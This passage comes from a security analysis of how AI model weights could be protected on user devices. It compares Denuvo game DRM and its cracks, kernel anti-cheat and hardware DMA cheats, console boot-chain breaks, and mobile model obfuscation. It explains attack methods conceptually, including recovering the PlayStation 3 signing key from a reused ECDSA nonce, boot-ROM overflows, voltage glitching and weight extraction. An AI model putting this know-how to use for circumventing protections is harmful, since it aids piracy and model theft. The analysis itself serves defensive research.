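A stronger version appeared in October, in *Star Wars: Galactic Racer*. According to GSMinfo (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, the existing bypass didn't work on it, but an improved one did by the end of the month, and a full crack was reported in November. GSMinfo gives no technical details and doesn't name the people responsible, so the exact dates are uncertain. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* also lists *Galactic Racer* among the games that crackers had attacked. If the dates are right, the new version protected the game for up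 to a few weeks, which by Volckmann's estimate could have prevented a substantial part of the possible loss.

Updates can do less for games that are already out, because someone who has a working pirated copy can keep it and ignore the new version, just as Blu-ray's new keys did nothing to old discs. But the pirate misses later improvements to the game. voices38's Denuvo-free copy of *Crimson Desert* was based on the 16 July version, according to Notebookcheck's *Crimson Desert Denuvo DRM removed*, so the publisher could still offer paying customers something newer.

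Microsoft's planned Windows Baseline Protection may help, as it would let a game run only on PCs with these defences turned on.

### Suing the crackers

In 2018, Bulgarian police arrested a 21-year-old cracker known as Voksi after Denuvo took legal action against him. They seized his computer, and he promised to stop, TechPowerUp reported.

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38, an anonymous game cracker, in a federal court in California for releasing cracks for 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in the games, so it relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing technical protection (Tom's Hardware, *Denuvo sues anonymous game cracker ‘voices38’ over alleged DRM circumvention*). It asked for damages and an order against cracking any game with Denuvo, including future ones. voices38 replied on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal" (VGC, *Denuvo sues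 game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026).

DenuvOwO, a group that had released bypasses for more than 60 games, broke up later in September. It gave no official reason, but Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* notes that one member reportedly mentioned the lawsuit as a concern. CS.RIN.RU removed links to the group's work and banned some of its members. voices38 released nothing for about a month, but Van der Sar points out that nobody knew whether this had anything to do with the lawsuit.

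On 16 October, the court allowed Denuvo to demand account records from three companies. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* describes what Denuvo got from them, based on its own court filing.

- The chat service Discord had only a deleted account with no email address, phone number or internet address.
- Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing.
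- Valve, which runs Steam, supplied records for seven accounts. They had seven different email addresses and various billing names, with activity in countries including Germany, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan.

Someone had changed one Steam account's name to "[deleted]" on the day the court gave its permission, which Denuvo took as a sign that voices38 knew about the case. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026) that voices38 has denied owning any of the seven accounts. In late November Denuvo asked for another 90 days, until 15 March 2027, to find out whom it was suing.

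By then voices38 had resumed cracking games, starting with *Atomfall* in October and following with *Phantom Blade Zero* in November, less than a month after its release. According to eTeknix, *Phantom Blade Zero* had already sold over 4 million copies across all platforms, but we can't tell from this whether Denuvo helped, because we don't know how many it would have sold with a crack available on the first day.

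Even a short delay could be valuable. If a lawsuit delays a crack from week one to week five, the loss falls from 20% to about 7% under the halving rule. Legal threats are probably most effective when very few people can do the work, as was true of traditional cracks between 2020 and 2025. They are less useful against a method that others can copy. Some of DenuvOwO's code is already public, as IT之家's *破解组织 DenuvOwO 被曝已解散* reports, so new people can continue the group's work without it.

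### Many games, one shared weakness

Denuvo did delay cracks, and Volckmann's study gives good reason to think the delay was worth money, though the exact amount is uncertain. But publishers had no guarantee of a delay. TorrentFreak reports that Irdeto accepts it can't defeat piracy and would like games to go uncracked for weeks again.

A publisher in 2025 might have expected a 20% chance of a crack in week one, a 30% chance of one in week six, and a 50% chance that its game would stay uncracked past week twelve. On the $50 million game, its average loss would be 0.2 × $10 million + 0.3 × $2.5 million, or $2.75 million, ignoring the small loss after week twelve. Compared with a certain crack in week one, Denuvo would save it $7.25 million on average. If the game then came out in 2026 and everyone could play a pirated copy on the first day, Denuvo would save it nothing, even though its estimate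 could have been reasonable when it signed the contract.

A publisher with ten games couldn't spread this risk as it might have expected to, because all ten took their hardware readings from the same layers of the PC. Denuvo protected each game separately, so a crack for one didn't open the others, and for years this kept most of them safe. Once pirates could falsify the hardware readings, the differences between the games gave them little protection. The long record of uncracked games had shown that few people could undo Denuvo's obfuscation, but not that the layers beneath it were secure.

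An AI developer could make the same mistake if it disguised its model differently in every app but relied on the same part of every phone or PC to keep the device's owner out. A pirate can play a bypassed game without removing or understanding any of Denuvo's code. If a developer only wanted people to pay for its model, a bypass like this would do as much harm as a full extraction. A bypass alone might not be enough for a rival that wanted to retrain the model. But a hypervisor can also read the memory of the programs running above it, where the weights may be unencrypted, and a copied model may stay useful long after a game's launch window would have closed.

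## Kernel-level anti-cheat software

Denuvo runs outside the Windows kernel, but the makers of competitive online games moved their protection into the kernel years ago. Riot Games has shipped a kernel driver called Vanguard with its shooter *Valorant* since 2020, and many other publishers use Easy Anti-Cheat or BattlEye. These products try to stop a PC's owner from reading or changing a running program's memory, and a developer who ships model weights to PCs would like to do the same.

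### Data the player should not see

In an online shooter, the server sends each player's PC the positions of opponents, often including those behind walls, because the PC has to draw them the moment they come into view. The game doesn't display the hidden ones, but their positions are in its memory. A wallhack is a cheat that reads these positions and outlines the opponents on the screen. An aimbot uses the positions to aim the player's weapon.

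The safest defense is not to send the data. In *World of Tanks*, according to *GAN-Aimbots* (2022), the player's PC doesn't receive an enemy's location until the enemy is in the line of sight. This is harder in a faster game, where the server has to send an opponent's position slightly early so that the opponent doesn't appear suddenly to a player with a slow connection. A cheat can read the position before the opponent is in view. Withholding hidden positions also doesn't stop aimbots, which can target opponents already on screen.

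The server can also look for inhuman play, because it records what every player does. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) points out that cheaters have to outperform others to benefit. But someone who uses a wallhack only to decide which corridor to avoid may look like a good player.

### What a kernel driver does

An anti-cheat program without kernel privileges has to request the contents of the game's memory from Windows, and a cheat running in the kernel can intercept the request and return false data. s4dbrd's *How Kernel Anti-Cheats Work* gives this as the reason anti-cheat makers moved their software into the kernel too.

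Anti-cheat developers have an advantage in the kernel because Windows normally loads only drivers with an approved signature, which Riot can get and a cheat seller can't. The seller also needs a product that ordinary customers can install, so requiring a modified version of Windows is impractical. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a weaker kind of device-owner attacker, who runs unaltered Windows and starts with fewer privileges than the anti-cheat software. Cheat sellers still have one advantage over virus writers, because the user wants the attack to succeed and will help it along, as the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* notes.

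*If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) describes what four of these drivers do. Vanguard and FACEIT Anti-Cheat, which belongs to a competitive gaming platform, start when Windows does so they can check any driver that loads later. If a player turns Vanguard off, *Valorant* won't run again until they restart the PC. BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat start only when the game does, so a cheat can install itself first.

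The drivers also restrict access to the game's memory. A Windows program must obtain a handle, a kind of pass, before it can read another program's memory. Easy Anti-Cheat lists all the open handles and flags any program that has one for the game without permission. Vanguard also hides part of the memory. A processor finds a program's data with a page table, which translates the program's addresses into locations in physical memory. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) explains that Vanguard keeps a second, secret table for *Valorant* and switches to it only while approved parts of the game are running. A cheat that uses the ordinary table won't find data reachable only through the secret one, such as enemies' positions.

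While the game runs, the drivers scan memory for known cheats and for executable code that doesn't belong to any known program. BattlEye also checks whether the PC is connected to a cheat seller's server. Cheats often contact a server to confirm that the customer has paid, because cheat sellers also have to deal with piracy.

The drivers report what they find. If BattlEye suspects a player, its server sends extra scanning code to that player's PC. FACEIT typically waits up to a week after the incident to ban a cheater, so that cheat makers can't tell which action led to the ban.

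Some defences also make each player's copy of the game different. One system described in *Watching the Watchers* repeatedly patches each copy so that important values are stored in different places. A cheat maker must then write either a separate cheat for each copy or one that can search for the values.

### From user programs to attached hardware

Cheat makers got back into the kernel by using drivers that other companies had signed. If a signed driver has a bug that lets programs write to kernel memory, a cheat can install the driver, which Windows accepts, and exploit the bug to load its own unsigned code. Anti-cheat makers keep lists of such drivers and block them. Collins and colleagues examined four vulnerable drivers that criminals had used in malware attacks and found that several anti-cheat products blocked all four. They concluded that cheats and anti-cheats develop faster than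 malware and the security software that companies use against it.

Because a list cannot block a driver whose flaw is unknown to the defenders, Vanguard marks as non-executable the areas of kernel memory where injected code usually ends up. An attempt to run code there causes a processor error, and Vanguard can then examine the code. Windows would normally crash the PC when it detected Vanguard's changes to the kernel, so Vanguard suppresses the part of Windows that checks for them.

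Some cheat makers then moved below the kernel by using hypervisors, as pirates later did against Denuvo. Anti-cheat makers responded by trying to detect hypervisors. Easy Anti-Cheat, for example, tries an instruction that should fail on an ordinary PC, and blocks the game if the instruction succeeds.

The most expensive cheats run on a second computer. The cheater fits the gaming PC with a card that uses direct memory access (DMA), a standard feature that lets hardware such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. The card passes the game's data to the second computer, and another device sends the cheat's mouse movements back as though they came from a real mouse. Such a setup can cost $6,000, according to *Valorant anti-cheat update soft-bricks $6,000 cheating hardware* (Tom's Hardware).

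Anti-cheat software can check what each attached device reports itself to be, so the cards are set up to report that they are something ordinary, such as a network card. The software can then test whether a supposed network card behaves like one. A stronger defence is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), a hardware component that restricts which areas of memory each attached device may use. If the IOMMU works, it restricts even a well-disguised card.

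The IOMMU has to be active before a cheat can use the card, and whatever starts first on a PC can interfere with what starts later. Publishers therefore began to also require Secure Boot and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can hold keys and record which software started the PC. 何 (2026) reports in *Vanguard反作弊系統深入核心 PC遊戲架構迎來鎖定時代* that Riot requires both for *League of Legends* on Windows 11. Sims reports in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud* that *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* added remote attestation of how the PC started.

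### Firmware that reported a protection it had not started

All of these checks rely on the PC reporting its own state accurately. In December 2025 Riot Games disclosed that the firmware on some motherboards, the built-in software that runs before Windows, reported to Windows that DMA protection was on when it had failed to start the IOMMU properly. For a short time during start-up, a card could insert code into memory and hide it before Vanguard loaded.

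CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) confirms this account and lists affected boards from ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI. The center had notified these manufacturers on 14 August, four months before it made the flaw public. They released new firmware, but each owner had to install it.

Riot blocked *Valorant* on certain PCs until their owners updated the firmware or turned on missing protections. It chose PCs that were configured like those of known cheaters, and told players that a restriction didn't necessarily mean it suspected them. It was also considering the same requirement for everyone at the highest levels of play.

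In May 2026 Riot updated Vanguard to block many DMA cards, and told their owners they now had a "$6k paperweight". According to Tom's Hardware, the hardware worked again after the owner reinstalled Windows, so reports that the update had destroyed PCs were misleading. Cheat makers are now turning to image recognition, according to 何. A program that uses only the screen image can aim for the player, but it can't reveal opponents behind walls.

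### Stronger protection and dearer cheats

Collins and colleagues' 2024 study is unusually good evidence about device-owner attacks, because cheat sellers advertise their prices and say when their products aren't working. Cheats usually cost between $10 and $240 a month. The researchers studied 80 websites and estimated sales from their traffic, assuming that between 0.7% and 4% of visitors buy something, the usual range for online shops. They estimated that the sites together had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and earned $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. These figures may be too low, because according to court records one seller sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the researchers' method gave 3,699 at most.

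They then ran 14 tests on the protection of 11 shooter games in late 2023. They tried, for example, to change game files, attach a debugger, inject code and load prohibited drivers. They ranked the games by how well the anti-cheat software responded. Separately, they monitored the status pages of nine sellers for 37 days.

| Game, strongest protection first | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average share of time cheats worked |
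|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 70% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 88% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 83% |
| Overwatch 2 | User program | 74% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User program | 86% |
| Team Fortress 2 (equal with Counter-Strike 2) | User program | 100% (one cheat) |
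| Battlefield 1 | User program | 98% |

The correlation between a game's protection and the average price of its cheats was 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with price. These are asking prices, and they may also reflect what players will pay for an undetected cheat, but such a strong relationship is hard to explain unless better protection makes cheats more expensive to produce.

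The evidence that protection keeps cheats from working is weaker. The correlation between a game's protection and how often its cheats worked was −0.765, but with only 11 games, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.94 to −0.31. The relationship also depends on the games at the top and bottom of the table. Among the six in the middle, cheats for the better-protected games tended to work more often. *Warzone*'s driver missed all the kernel-based tests, yet cheats for *Warzone* were down more often than those for *Battlefield 2042*.

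If the sellers' pages were accurate, at least one cheat worked throughout the 37 days for ten of the 11 games, including *Valorant*. Riot, *Valorant*'s developer, can still benefit if half the cheats are not working on a typical day, because fewer of its players will meet a cheater. A model developer would not benefit in the same way, because one working tool could leak the weights.

### What honest players give up

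*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) describes a tension between privacy and the power to observe, since kernel anti-cheats are effective because they have privileges like those of a rootkit. A rootkit is malware that hides deep in a system. Dorner and Klausner gave each anti-cheat product one point for each of seven properties common in rootkits:

- evading detection;
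- disguising its code;
- starting with the computer;
- giving its operator remote control;
- sending out information;
- manipulating network traffic;
- being difficult to remove.

They called a product rootkit-like if it had at least four points. FACEIT got five, Vanguard four, BattlEye three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. Flame, a rootkit that Kaspersky Lab found in the Middle East in 2012, also got five. FACEIT isn't as dangerous as Flame just because their scores match. All four products got a point for disguising their code, which is common in copy protection, and FACEIT got another partly because it had no clear removal instructions. The products still raise privacy concerns. Easy Anti-Cheat, for instance, continuously sends its servers data about the drivers and modules on a player's PC, whether or not it has detected signs of cheating.

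A bug in a kernel driver can also crash the whole PC. Players have blamed Vanguard for such crashes since its launch, according to PCGamesN's *Valorant's new Vanguard update seems to be bricking cheaters' PCs*. Sims gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update to a kernel-level scanner disabled millions of Windows PCs.

Anti-cheat software keeps some people from playing at all. *League of Legends* lost Linux support when Riot added Vanguard in 2024. Buyers of Valve's Steam Machine, which costs at least $1,049, can't play some of the largest online games for the same reason, according to *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* (Homola, 2026). Hardware bans can also hit the wrong person. Anti-cheat software identifies a PC by details such as its network addresses and disk serial numbers, so that banned players can't return just by opening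 a new account. But *Buying used CPUs can expose users to existing bans from anti-cheat engines* (Morales, 2026) reports that a used processor may still carry its previous owner's ban, which the buyer can't check for before paying.

Riot has reduced one of these drawbacks. Players with up-to-date Windows 11 whose PCs pass six security checks can let Vanguard load only when needed, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026). If Windows can guarantee that nothing malicious loaded earlier, Riot has less reason to load Vanguard at startup.

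### Windows baseline protection

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft announced a standard way for any program to ask for such a guarantee. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) lists eight requirements, all of which Windows already supports:

- a security processor (a TPM);
- Secure Boot;
- virtualisation-based security;
- memory integrity, which keeps malicious code out of protected parts of Windows;
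- signed drivers only;
- drivers that meet Microsoft's certification rules;
- protection against kernel debuggers;
- blocking of drivers with known flaws.

Windows checks at start-up whether all eight are in force and gives a single yes or no. Turning any of them off requires a restart, so a program needs to check only once. It can request the yes or no, a list of what is missing, or a hardware-backed token that a server can verify. The local answer isn't much use against a PC's owner, who may be able to alter the program so that it ignores a "no". A server, however, can withhold something the program needs unless the token is valid.

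Microsoft plans a general release in 2027 and will add requirements in later versions. The app's developer decides how the app responds to a failed check. It might show a warning, limit some features or refuse to start, as Mynavi News explains. Adobe and the gaming platform Battle.net are among the early testers, but TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that none of the testers has announced plans to lock anyone out. Denuvo hasn't said whether it will use the check's result against the hypervisor bypass.

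Many honest users would fail the check. In 2022, Microsoft told gamers they could turn off memory integrity for better performance. Windows began turning it on automatically on more PCs in October 2026 but left it off where the owner had disabled it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will expand Windows 11 Memory Integrity feature to more PCs* (2026). When Dorner and Klausner wrote, FACEIT also told players to turn it off so that its driver could monitor the system better. If FACEIT still does, its players can't both follow that instruction and pass the check.

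A developer could use the token to control access to a model's weights, with the server sending the decryption key only to PCs that pass. This would exclude owners who had switched off these defences to load their own drivers, and it would make many of cheat makers' methods much harder to use. The developer would not have to write a kernel driver for these checks.

But the eight requirements protect Windows from malicious code, not apps from the PC's owner. None of them stops the owner from running an ordinary program that reads another program's memory, which is why games have drivers that block such access. A model would still need a similar driver or a TEE. Microsoft's list also omits the IOMMU, so a PC might pass with a DMA card attached. The list blocks only drivers with known flaws. The motherboards of 2025 also showed that a server can verify a signed report correctly and still be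 wrong about the machine.

### A thief who needs only one read

Anti-cheat software can work without being very reliable, because a cheater has to come back to the publisher's server for every match. If the software has a 5% chance of detecting a cheater in each match, the chance of playing 100 matches undetected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Someone who copies a model's weights needs to succeed only once, and would have a 95% chance of escaping detection by the same software. They can also disconnect the PC from the internet first, so that the software can't report the copying.

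Bans work because cheaters want to keep playing. A player who loses an account loses their progress, and a hardware ban may force them to replace parts of the PC. A ban wouldn't stop someone who has stolen a model's weights, because they can run the weights on another computer that never contacts the developer. FACEIT can wait a week before banning a player, but a thief can copy an 8 GB model out of memory in eight seconds at 1 GB per second.

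Updates have a similar effect on cheats. After one update to *The Finals*, half of the cheats that Collins and colleagues were monitoring stopped working within a day, and customers had to wait for the sellers to repair them. The data a cheat reads also loses its value almost at once, because an opponent's position is useless after the match. Copied weights need no such repairs and stay useful for much longer.

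Higher prices deter casual cheaters more than they would someone serious about stealing model weights. Few people will spend $6,000 to win a free game, but a company that wanted a rival's model might consider that very cheap.

After sending the weights, the developer can still threaten to withhold future models. This might deter a business partner who needs the next version more than it wants to keep the current one, but it won't deter someone who wanted only one copy and gave a false name.

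## Game consoles: hardware the vendor designs itself

Riot's checks failed on some PCs because another company's motherboard firmware gave Windows false information. A console maker is less exposed to such faults because it specifies the chip, controls the start-up code and operating system, and runs the game store. Two speakers disagreed about how much this control helps. In *The Power of Physical Access*, Trent (2019) argued that console protection will always fail against people who have physical access to the machine, and used the Nintendo Switch as his example. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), who had led the development of the Xbox One's security at Microsoft, accepted that hackers had broken every earlier console but said the trend had ended with the PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One.

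### From boot ROM to game

A console maker wants its machine to run only approved programs, so it signs each one with a private key that never leaves its offices. The console checks these signatures in a chain, using the matching public key.

1. When the owner switches the console on, the processor runs the boot ROM, a small program built permanently into the chip.
2. The boot ROM loads the bootloader from ordinary storage, and runs it only if its signature is valid.
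3. The bootloader checks the hypervisor and the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks each game.

If someone alters a game, its signature no longer matches. If they also alter the operating system so that it accepts the game, the bootloader rejects the operating system, and so on back to the boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite, not even the manufacturer. The manufacturer can fix every later stage with an update, but a mistake in the boot ROM stays in every console it has sold.

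Old software also has valid signatures, so an owner might reinstall a version with a known flaw. Consoles can prevent this with fuses, tiny links in the chip that software can blow but not restore. An important update blows another fuse, and the console then rejects any version made for fewer blown fuses.

A console can check a signature without holding a secret. An owner who reads the public key out of the chip can't sign anything with it. However, signatures only control which programs run. Keeping a game's contents secret requires encryption, and the console has to contain the key.

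### PlayStation 3: the same random number twice

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that anyone could calculate Sony's private signing key from the signatures on its software. Sony's signature algorithm, ECDSA, requires a new secret number (a nonce) for each signature, but Sony used the same one every time.

Let d be the private key, k the nonce, and z a number calculated from the program. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k, and the second satisfies sk = z + rd. Two signatures with the same k give

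```
k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)
d = (s₁k − z₁) / r
```

For example, suppose r is 5, one program has z = 9 and s = 11, and another has z = 1 and s = 9. Then k is 8/2, or 4, and d is (44 − 9)/5, or 7. (Real signatures use remainders after division by a huge prime number, but the method is the same.)

With the signing key d, people could sign their own programs and the PlayStation 3 would accept them. Sony changed the keys for later software, but it could not replace some of the start-up code in consoles already sold, and that code still accepted the old key.

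Encryption didn't protect the games either. According to a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, attackers spent years trying to break the console's hypervisor before finding that the operating system for games was much easier to attack, through the USB port. The hypervisor trusted that system and decrypted games for it. A phone with a strong protected area could have the same weakness if that area released weights to any app with the right signature, because an attacker could take over the app.

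### Nintendo Switch: a flaw in permanent code

The Switch went on sale in March 2017. Its Nvidia processor had a recovery mode that could receive a program over USB before the normal start-up. In April 2018 researchers disclosed that the boot ROM could copy more data from the USB connection than it had room for. The excess overwrote nearby memory, so an attacker could run their own code before the console checked any signature.

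Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026) reports that the consoles with the flaw include the first units from 2017 and some from 2018. Their owners can run unapproved code without adding a chip. Nintendo corrected later units at the factory, so their owners need a modchip, an extra chip that interferes with the start-up, to do the same. Nintendo could ban modified consoles from its online services, but it could not fix the flaw in the early units.

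Neither break required new mathematics or an expensive laboratory. In *SoK*, a review of circuit board attacks that covers console modchips, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) similarly blame implementation errors and security architecture.

### Xbox One: making an attack cost more than ten games

3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports how Chen explained the design of Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in November 2013. Console makers sell the machine below cost and make their money on games, so his team treated the owner as the attacker. Because they assumed the owner could connect equipment to every pin of every chip, they trusted nothing from the disc drive, the hard disk or even the memory. They trusted only the main processor, whose parts were too small to alter at a reasonable cost.

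The team aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. It did not try to stop someone with a chip manufacturer's equipment. An owner who would otherwise buy eight games at $60 each could save only $480 through piracy, which is less than the attack would cost.

This works for a console because every pirate needs a hacked console. Someone who decrypts a game on an Xbox can put the copy online, but unhacked Xboxes won't run it. A copied model runs on any computer with enough memory. If 10,000 people use the copy, a $600 extraction costs six cents per person, and even a $1 million extraction costs only $100 per person. A model developer would have to make one extraction cost more than the model's total worth to everyone who might receive it.

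The Xbox One has a security processor on the same chip as its main processor. Only code running on the security processor can use certain keys, according to Xbox One Research's *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*. The most important key is available only while the boot ROM is running, according to 3mdeb. The console decrypts a game and re-encrypts it under a different key before putting it in memory, so tapping the memory chips doesn't reveal the game. Microsoft also changed keys between versions. Someone who broke one version could not use that break to decrypt or run later updates, according to the abstract of Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

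Microsoft also gave hobbyists a legal alternative. In developer mode, which at first required a small fee, they could install their own programs, including emulators of older consoles. Xbox One Research notes that the console loads a separate set of keys in this mode, so it can't decrypt shop-bought games.

In July 2024 two researchers released Collateral Damage, an Xbox exploit that used an app from Microsoft's store to attack a flaw in the Windows kernel. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, it gave control only of the virtual machine for apps, which developer mode already offered. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app. One commenter on Hacker News says that people used the exploit to copy games, so the separation between apps and games may have been less complete than it seemed.

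### The boot ROM falls in 2026

Markus Gaasedelen broke the boot ROM itself and presented the attack at the RE//verse conference in early 2026. He used voltage glitching, cutting the processor's voltage for a tiny fraction of a second so that it skips or garbles an instruction. Microsoft had prepared for this by adding random delays and switching off the connections engineers use for testing, so Gaasedelen had to infer what the code was doing from signals such as power consumption.

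Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes two glitches. One stops the boot ROM from turning on its memory protection. The other disturbs the boot ROM while it copies data from storage, so the processor jumps into the attacker's data and runs it as code. This happens before any signature check, so stronger signatures would not help. The attacker can then decrypt all the firmware and run any code.

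Finding the right timing took millions of trial runs. Each glitch now works about 1% of the time, so both work about once in 10,000 attempts. iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* gives a rate of about one in a million. If each attempt took two seconds, the average wait would be about five and a half hours at the higher rate and 23 days at the lower one. Few people would wait that long every time they wanted to play a pirated game, but someone stealing model weights would have to succeed only once.

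The attack works only on the original Xbox One, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026). *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) mentions that Microsoft had already added protection against glitches to the later Xbox One X. Microsoft can't add this protection to the older chips.

| Console | Launch | What attackers broke | Time until the break was public | Could an update repair it? |
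|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Signing key, December 2010 | About 4 years | Partly |
| Switch | March 2017 | Boot ROM, April 2018 | About 13 months | No |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Virtual machine for apps, July 2024 | Over 10 years | Yes |
| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | Boot ROM, early 2026 | Over 12 years | No |

Someone may have broken these consoles earlier and kept it secret, and a company stealing a rival's model would also have good reason to keep quiet. Chen also overrated the PlayStation 4's security. fail0verflow's *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit* had already described how to get into the console's kernel through its web browser, though only on older firmware versions.

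### Would the same defences protect a model?

It isn't clear how much the Xbox One's engineering contributed to its long survival. Some commenters on Hacker News think hardly anyone cared about breaking it, since most of its games also ran on PCs and hobbyists had developer mode. Another says the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor but were "outgunned". Both explanations are probably partly right. Failed attempts to break a system are also weak evidence that it has no flaws. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, on icode4.coffee, is by a researcher who had examined many of that console's system calls nearly 15 years before publishing an exploit, and had found nothing noteworthy.

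Hobbyists have little reason to attack a phone's model if they can download a similar one for free, so openly available models may serve the same purpose as a console's developer mode. Free models would not satisfy a rival that wanted the phone's particular model, or anyone else if the phone's model were much better.

Custom silicon is harder for a model developer to arrange than for a console maker. Apple is close to a console maker because it designs the iPhone's processor and operating system and runs the App Store. Most Android phones and PCs combine parts from several companies, and the model's developer often controls none of them. Microsoft has brought some of the Xbox approach to PCs with Pluton, a security circuit built into the processor so that attackers can't read keys from the motherboard's wires, as the podcast Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons explains. But hiding the key doesn't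 protect weights that sit unencrypted in memory. A phone that keeps an 8 GB model encrypted in memory and produces five word fragments a second has to decrypt about 40 GB a second. The Xbox One suggests that such memory encryption is feasible if the chip's designers plan for it from the start.

Per-device keys help less. A console gets developer privileges from a certificate that Microsoft ties to that machine, so copying the certificate to another console doesn't work. An AI developer could likewise encrypt its weights differently for each phone, but every copy would decrypt to the same weights.

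Console updates are effective because players want new games. In September 2026 a PlayStation 5 jailbreak called Relapse worked on system versions up to 13.60. Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation* reports that some games already required version 14.00, so owners had to choose between the jailbreak and those games. Within a month a hacker called Gezine appeared to have broken into the kernel of version 14.10. Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026) notes that pirates would still need to break the hypervisor to copy games. By contrast, someone trying to extract an AI model already on their phone can refuse all updates and keep attacking the old version.

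The skilled labour an attack requires may also become cheaper. In October 2026, sixteen months after the Switch 2 launched, Sammy Hajhamid published a jailbreak for it. According to Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026), he found the flaw with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, in a project of about two weeks. Codex could control the console and see its screen, and a remote-controlled switch pressed the power button after each crash. Infobae calls the break complete, but Comptoir Hardware points out that it doesn't reach the kernel or run copied games. Even so, a vendor that sets a target like Chen's $600 should allow for attacks becoming cheaper while its devices are in use.

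### The same content on other machines

The Xbox One's boot ROM could not protect a game that was also sold for PCs, where its publisher had to rely on something like Denuvo. Even a version made only for consoles could end up on PCs. According to a commenter on Hacker News, enthusiasts got the Xbox One edition of *Minecraft* running on PCs, and then someone leaked source code from 2014 that included a PC version.

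A model's weights may likewise be stored on phones, on the developer's servers, at a cloud company and with several business partners. Suppose the chance of a leak in a given year is 1% from the phones and 3% from each of five partners, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then about 15%, and making the phones perfectly secure would reduce it only to about 14%. The developer could prevent partners from leaking the phones' model by training a separate one for phones and giving it to nobody else, but anyone who wanted that model would then have to attack a phone.

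## Models inside mobile apps: hardening, rooting and instrumentation

Unlike a console maker, a phone app developer usually controls only the app. Well over a thousand popular apps still contain AI models, mostly small ones that recognise faces, read bank cards or retouch photos. Researchers have extracted these models in bulk since 2018, so phone apps provide the most direct evidence of what happens to weights on users' devices.

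### What a developer can add

An Android app arrives as a package, a compressed archive that anyone can unpack on a PC. If the model is an ordinary file inside it, the attacker has nothing more to do. Developers can make extraction more difficult with several kinds of protection, known together as hardening:

- encryption, which makes the model file unreadable until the app decrypts it;
- obfuscation of the app's code, which hides the decryption routine and its key;
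- root and debugger detection, which stops the app if the owner seems to have taken control of the phone or of the running program;
- self-integrity checks, which look for changes to the app's own code;
- attestation, in which Google's Play Integrity or Apple's App Attest vouches for the app and the phone to the developer's server.

A server evaluates the attestation, whereas all the other checks run on the attacker's own phone.

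Encryption has become fairly easy to add. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mentions Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML as products that provide it. But the phone needs the key to decrypt the model, and some developers have put the key in the same package as the model.

### Disguising the model

A standard model file lists the layers and weights in a documented format. Some tools rewrite the model so that the file is harder to interpret or useless outside its app. The table shows results that *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collected for three of these tools.

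| Tool | What it does | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renames layers, hides weights, adds extra layers | Structure looks less like the original (similarity 0.67) | About 1% slower, 20% more memory, 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger package |
| DynaMO | Disguises weights in linked layers | Share of weights recovered falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| MMGuard | Makes the model depend on a key from its app | Copied model file gives useless answers | Start-up takes 50% to 69% longer |

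ModelObfuscator was vulnerable to dynamic instrumentation, and DynaMO was developed in response. It changes the weights in different layers so that the changes cancel out. For example, if one layer multiplies a number by 3 and a later layer multiplies the result by 4, the developer can store 6 and 2 instead, because both pairs multiply to 12. The app still gives the right answers, but anyone who reads the file gets both weights wrong.

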